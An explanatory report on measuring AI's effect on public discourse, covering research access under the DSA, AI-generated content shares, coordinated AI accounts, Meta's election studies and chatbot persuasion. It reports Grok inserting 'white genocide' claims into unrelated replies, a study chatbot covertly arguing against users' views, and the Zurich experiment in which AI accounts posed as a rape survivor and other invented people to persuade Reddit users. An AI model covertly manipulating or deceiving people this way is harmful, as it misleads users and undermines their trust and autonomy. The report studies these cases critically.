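Researchers have the strongest claim to logs of conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. For other conversations, they would have to rely on the "related systems" argument. OpenAI could cite Facebook, whose designation does not cover private messages, as Verfassungsblog notes. The comparison is imperfect because users write both sides of a private message exchange, whereas OpenAI's model writes the replies in every ChatGPT conversation, and researchers could reasonably want to study those replies.

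If regulators allowed access only to ChatGPT's searches, the data would give a misleading picture of the chatbot's accuracy. OpenAI added search partly because the model was unreliable on current events without it, so the data would leave out the answers most likely to be out of date.

Such a request has little precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to examine whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, take readers away from news sites. But according to Weller, nobody had won approval by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving data.

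### Confidentiality and aggregate analysis

Chat logs can be more revealing than a record of someone's feed, because people explain their problems in their own words. Among the people Karnam and colleagues studied, health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, and most had disclosed personal data to ChatGPT by mid-2025. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of ChatGPT users, respondents considered their chats about as sensitive as their browsing history. Removing names offers limited protection if a person has described their employer, village and illness.

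Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. This weakens the case for refusing all researchers access on grounds of confidentiality, but it doesn't justify giving more people access. Users who object to contractors reading their chats may object to academics reading them too.

Donation is the method that best respects users' choices. Donors to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study ran a script on their own computers that removed names and contact details before they uploaded anything. But a donor's consent doesn't cover the friends and relatives they wrote about.

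Aggregate analysis is a promising compromise. Anthropic has built a system that groups Claude conversations by topic and is designed to protect users' privacy. A regulator could require something similar for outside research. Researchers would write the questions and classification rules, the company would run them on its logs, and only totals for groups above a minimum size would leave its servers. Before an election, a team could learn how many conversations mentioned each party, which websites ChatGPT cited and how often it declined to answer, without reading any chats.

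Researchers would, however, have to trust the company to run the analysis correctly, and they couldn't read the conversations that the software misclassified. They could first test the same software on donated chats, much as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked their classifiers against human judgements. An independent auditor could then examine a small sample of the real logs in a secure environment.

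Totals are enough to establish how common something is. Researchers need full conversations, preferably donated by users and linked to surveys, to see how a chatbot leads a hesitant voter towards one candidate over twenty exchanges, because that depends on the wording and order of the replies.

### Assistants inside social platforms

Grok is easier to study than ChatGPT in part because some of its replies are public posts on X. In May 2025, it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Users could compare the replies and quickly saw that something was wrong. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. If a private chatbot had the same fault, each user would see only their own strange answer and have no way of knowing that others had received it too.

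Researchers also have a firmer legal claim to Grok's public replies than to ChatGPT's conversations. The Commission has said that large AI models can fall under the DSA if a company integrates them into a designated service, according to Agence Europe. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. The right to public data should therefore cover Grok's public replies like other posts. Users' private chats with Grok raise the same problems as their chats with ChatGPT.

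Conversations with assistants in messaging apps may be the hardest for researchers to access. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp as a very large online platform under the DSA because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, so private chats with Meta's assistant on WhatsApp could fall outside the DSA's researcher access rules. Donated ChatGPT histories don't fill that gap because they leave out people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp.

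## What remains unmeasured about AI's influence on public discourse

Four questions about AI's effects are still open: how much of what people see is AI-generated, how common coordinated AI-run accounts are, how ranking affects whole populations over years, and how far chatbots change political views in ordinary use. Researchers have some evidence on each, but the companies hold most of the data that would settle them.

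### The AI-generated share of posts and views

The best estimates are for the open web, because anyone can download large parts of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had archived since 2019. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% on the least linked, so people who mostly visit major sites probably see less AI text than the average suggests.

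Even for the open web, estimates of how much text is AI-written depend on the method. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages, also from Common Crawl, with one of the same detectors. It found signs of AI authorship on only about one in ten .com pages in its 2026 samples, although Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on .com and English-language pages than on others. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes and sampled differently.

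Social media has no comparable public archive, so Pangram, which sells AI detection, used a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll past them. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports the results for about a million posts over two months. AI wrote 40% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words and about a tenth of longer posts on Reddit and Substack. On X, it wrote a quarter of long articles and helped with another 23%.

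Pangram's figures are valuable because they measure what people saw. But people who install an AI detector aren't typical users. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, thinks they avoid AI posts, which would make the figures too low. The figures could instead be too high if these people work in fields where AI writing is unusually common.

Older data from Reddit gives much lower figures. *Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 communities from 2022 to 2024. AI-generated comments were rare overall, though their share reached 8.46% in r/teenagers in one month and never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics. The study used a strict threshold for labelling a comment AI-generated and analysed only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words), which cut the sample from 38 million comments to 9 million.

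The figures for video are worse because they don't show what share of videos is labelled as AI. TikTok said that more than 1.3 billion of its videos carried an AI label and that users uploaded over 100 million pieces of content a day, according to Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos*. The labelled videos therefore equal about 13 days of uploads, but TikTok did not give the total number of videos on the platform.

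Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, has tested what TikTok shows new accounts. The Next Web reported the result under the headline *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, but a heading in Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* puts the share at one in three. Kapwing defines slop partly as "careless, low-quality content", which is a matter of judgement. Neither figure describes what established users see.

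Some AI accounts reach large audiences. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) tracked 354 TikTok accounts whose 43,000 posts, most of them AI-made, drew 4.5 billion views, or about 105,000 per post. Without TikTok's total views for the same period, nobody outside the company can tell how large a share of viewing that was.

AI posts' share of all posts doesn't measure their share of views, because they may attract more or less attention than other posts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI involvement. They compared posts by the same author and found 1.5% more reactions and comments for each 0.1 increase in the score, or roughly 16% across the whole scale. The AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, which explained most of the difference.

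Researchers could answer much of this question with a random sample of post views. A platform could draw a million views and give researchers the post shown in each, along with its AI label and the result of any internal AI detection. The official research tools offer no such sample and omit the AI-detection results. Vetted researchers could request this data under Article 40(4) of the DSA, but regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026.

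### How removals distort the count

Researchers who collect posts late can badly misjudge what share of the posts users saw was AI-generated. Suppose users see 1,000 posts, of which 100 are AI-generated, and 70% of the AI posts and 20% of the others disappear before collection. AI posts would then make up 30 of the remaining 750, or 4%, compared with 10% of what users saw.

| | AI-generated | Other | Total | AI share |
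|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts users saw | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Removed before collection | 70 | 180 | 250 | 28% |
| Posts the researcher finds | 30 | 720 | 750 | 4% |

The researcher reports 4% when the true share was 10%. If the removal rates stayed the same, a sample of a million posts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

A researcher could correct the result by dividing the 30 surviving AI posts by their survival rate of 0.3 and the 720 others by theirs of 0.8, but only the platform has those rates. The researcher will also overestimate the AI share if people delete their own posts while spam accounts leave theirs up.

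These removal rates are hypothetical, but real removals are uneven too. In the TikTok feed that Bekavac and Mayer recorded, political posts disappeared more often than others. Between 7% and 10% of the missing posts had already passed a million plays, so a dataset collected later can omit posts that reached a large audience.

### Coordinated AI-run accounts

TikTok removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, according to Tubefilter (2026). That figure is a poor measure of coordinated AI networks, because a fake account may have nothing to do with AI and TikTok can't count the accounts it failed to catch. A rise in removals could mean that fake accounts are more common or that TikTok is better at finding them.

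AI companies have different evidence about the problem because some propagandists use their chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a China-linked campaign whose posts mostly received little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed it in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks campaigns by how far they spread. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced a ban on ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI placed this campaign higher, at the lower end of Category Three, and that it showed some signs of real audiences and had Telegram channels with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

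The campaigns OpenAI has caught seem to have had limited reach. But they may be unrepresentative, since a careful operator can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where OpenAI has no record of the output.

Outside researchers have exposed some large networks, such as the one Ichikawa and colleagues found on X. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identified more than two dozen coordinated channels that used synthetic presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. These cases show that such networks exist and can attract views, but not how common they are, because researchers don't know how many they missed.

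*TeleTwin* cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate on a simulated network run by language models. If real operators switch to such models, a researcher who keeps using an old detector may report a fall in bot activity while it is rising.

Schroeder and colleagues, who warn about AI swarms, say the harms to democracy depend on conditions such as platform design and business incentives. They also acknowledge that real grassroots campaigns can produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

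To estimate how common these networks are, investigators would need a random sample of active accounts, with their sign-up times, device and network records, and deleted posts. They could then look for accounts controlled by the same operator, even when the posts had nothing in common. The official research tools cover public content but not these records. Vetted researchers could request them, though platforms could reasonably object that a leak would help propagandists avoid detection.

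### Ranking over years and Meta's 2020 election studies

The independent feed experiments lasted six months at most, and no one has measured how a ranking system affects a whole country over a decade.

The 2020 US election studies show how much a company can add to research by cooperating. Academics designed experiments that Meta carried out on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. The academics had the final say over what they wrote.

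In the experiments, ranking strongly affected what people saw. But Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, concluded that changing participants' feeds or removing reshared posts did not reduce polarization during the election, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics. In another experiment, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of 25,925 Instagram users and a separate group of Facebook users, and found no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates.

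Outsiders could not have run these experiments alone, because browser extensions can't change the feeds in Meta's phone apps. The results are good evidence that a few specific changes, made for a few weeks or months, had little effect on participants' political attitudes.

The dispute over the chronological-feed experiment shows the weakness of research that relies on a company. Guess and colleagues ran the experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm around the election, some designed to show people less news from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues had noted only that a different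 ranking system might have given different results.

Bagchi and colleagues checked the effect in a separate dataset from Meta and found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, a period that covers just over half of the experiment. If that drop came entirely from the emergency changes and applied equally to the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 32%, not 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election rumours may have affected the figures. It suggests that the original finding overstated the reduction, but that the algorithm probably did reduce untrustworthy content.

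When the first results were published in 2023, Meta defended the project by saying that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and took no money from the company. This reasonably answers the charge that Meta controlled the conclusions, but not the later complaint about the algorithm. The academics could write what they liked and still be comparing the chronological feed with an unusual version of the normal one. *The New York Times* had reported that Facebook reversed some of the 63 changes, but Bagchi and colleagues say the timing and effects of most of them are still unknown to the public.

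Przemyslaw Grabowicz and his coauthors don't accuse Meta of making the changes to influence the study. Grabowicz, the senior author, applauded Facebook for adopting the stricter algorithm, according to Courthouse News. The group worries that a company could improve its ranking while researchers are watching and then change it back. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans in advance to prevent this sort of problem.

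Researchers could have settled much of this argument with a dated log of ranking changes. To measure long-term effects, they would also need a platform to use different rankings in different regions for several years and track opinions in each. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can get the results of tests that a platform has already run, but the article doesn't require a platform to run new ones. Checking past effects has also become harder. Bagchi and colleagues used a Facebook dataset that, when they wrote in 2024, the company had not updated since 2022.

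### Chatbots and political views

The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is strong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British adults exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for a political position. Conversations changed people's views more than a written message from the same model did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

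*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four companies' chatbots with human advocates on immigration. Participants either watched a video of an advocate for 30 to 60 seconds or chatted with a model for up to 500 seconds. The comparison is hard to interpret because someone who spends eight minutes on an issue may change their mind more than someone who spends one, whoever is arguing.

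Researchers assigned all these participants to have a persuasive conversation. Until recently, there was almost no evidence on what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

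| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

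The tenfold difference probably overstates the gap in lasting effects. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was strongest. If it faded as much in a month as the effect in the British experiments did, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly four times the covert effect.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to the experiment. They chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so the effect might be smaller in a presidential election. But they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. A company that tried harder to persuade users could have more influence, though it would risk losing customers. Even the restrained chatbot made people slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it.

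Political conversations are uncommon in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. These figures cover one company and one week, more than a month before the midterms.

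*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that political talk was a small but regular part of three public collections of chats, and was more common in longer conversations. The rate was highest in a collection of chats that users had chosen to share, so none of these rates should be taken as the rate for all users.

Researchers could learn much more if a company randomly varied a real chatbot's behaviour among consenting users, then linked their conversations to surveys before and after an election. The companies hold the logs and control their chatbots' instructions. Velez and colleagues had to build a replacement product and pay people to use it, which few research groups can afford.

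### The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a seriously unethical field experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them.

Some accounts claimed personal experiences that the model had invented, posing, for example, as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

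Reddit's r/changemyview lets users award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. In a draft paper, researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. But people who post there have asked others to change their minds, and a delta doesn't show whether the change lasted. The invented life stories in the AI comments may also have persuaded people because they seemed to be evidence, so the higher rate could be due to the lies as much as to the use of AI.

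The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

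The researchers defended the secrecy by saying people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI. That is a real scientific problem, but it didn't entitle them to experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part, some of whom were discussing painful subjects. Velez and colleagues also kept their chatbot's instructions secret, but their participants had joined a study and knew they might see persuasive material. Researchers can also use a browser extension to show AI comments only to volunteers.

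The Zurich experiment broke a rule that protected the community's members, so it would have been unacceptable even with better data access. Any safe harbour for researchers should leave such rules in place.

### Undisclosed AI in political advertising

Outsiders can do far more with political advertising because Meta and Google publish archives of the political ads they carry. A researcher can look up a campaign's ads, watch them and check whether each one discloses its use of AI.

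By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos from the 2026 US midterms that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI, Fortune reported. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for ordinary political posts, because no public archive contains them all.

The advertising figure covers only the videos that researchers recognised as AI-made, so it could miss convincing fakes, and it doesn't show whether the ads changed any votes. But another team can examine the same ads and dispute the result, which is impossible with most of what platforms report about AI content.

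### Claims about large and small harms

The existing evidence covers only a small part of the question of how much AI will damage democracy. People who expect great damage can cite the persuasion experiments, while those who think the danger is exaggerated can cite the campaigns that attracted little attention and the field experiment on covert persuasion.

Even the best field evidence can rule out little. Velez and colleagues estimated a change of 1 percentage point for the $1,500 payment, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The true effect could therefore be zero, or large enough to decide a close election if a widely used chatbot had the same effect on voters. To narrow the margin of error to half a point, they would have needed about 73,000 people to finish the study, a number that an AI company could easily recruit but a university team would struggle to reach.

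Neither a high score on a persuasion test nor a weak result in one field experiment is enough to tell whether a model will cause political harm. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. This is sensible, but outsiders can't do it for ChatGPT or Claude without data from OpenAI and Anthropic. They can at least ask a chatbot the same political questions repeatedly and watch for sudden changes, since a company can't covertly persuade users without changing some of the answers.

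### Gaps that access would not close

Better access would improve the evidence on all four questions without fully answering any of them.

| Question | What access could supply | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated share | Random samples of views, AI labels and removal rates | Whether AI wrote a short or edited text |
| Coordinated accounts | Device and sign-up records, including those of suspended accounts | Whether a person or a model wrote the posts |
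| Ranking over years | Logs of changes and results of internal tests | How the same society would have developed with a different ranking |
| Chatbots and political views | Conversations linked to consenting users' survey answers | Very small effects, and effects that spread to people who don't use chatbots |

The unreliable detection of AI-generated text is the hardest problem to solve. A platform can identify posts made with its own AI tools, but when someone pastes a chatbot's text into a post, the platform may have to guess, just as a researcher would.

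AI detectors need a reasonable amount of text, but much political argument online takes place in short comments. Wu and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 50 words because they were too short to score. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that a detector could separate AI from human writing in Reddit posts but only partly in comments, and its authors declined to estimate the AI share.

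When Visokay and colleagues tested the detector Binoculars on text in languages other than English, it caught only about 15% of the AI writing. A researcher who used it to compare countries could wrongly conclude that AI propaganda was mainly an English-language problem.

Small error rates can also distort a count when AI text is rare. If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct the result with a simple formula:

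true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5% of comments, catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. The true share of AI comments is then (5 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or about 3.8%. If the detector wrongly flags 4% of human text instead, the true share is (5 − 4) ÷ (80 − 4), or about 1.3%. A two-point increase in the false positive rate therefore cuts the estimate by about two-thirds. Visokay and colleagues estimated false positives partly from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, but human writing may have changed since then as people pick up phrases from chatbots.

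Researchers also have to decide what counts as AI-generated, which no amount of platform data can settle. Using a chatbot to correct grammar is very different from automating a hundred accounts. In Pangram's data, 25% of long X articles count as AI-generated if the term covers only fully AI-written articles, and 48% if it also covers AI-assisted ones.

Weak causal designs are a separate problem. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn authors who increased their use of AI received 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of the period studied. They also wrote longer posts and posted 10.7% more often, so they may simply have started putting more effort into LinkedIn. LinkedIn's complete records would show the same pattern more precisely, but not how much engagement those authors would have received without AI.

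Experiments can measure AI's effects on individuals, but its effects on a society are much harder to measure because people who never use a recommender system or a chatbot still talk to people who do. Regional experiments would miss some of these effects, since national news and friendships cross regional borders. Even with a company's full cooperation, researchers could not observe the same country over the same decade without AI.
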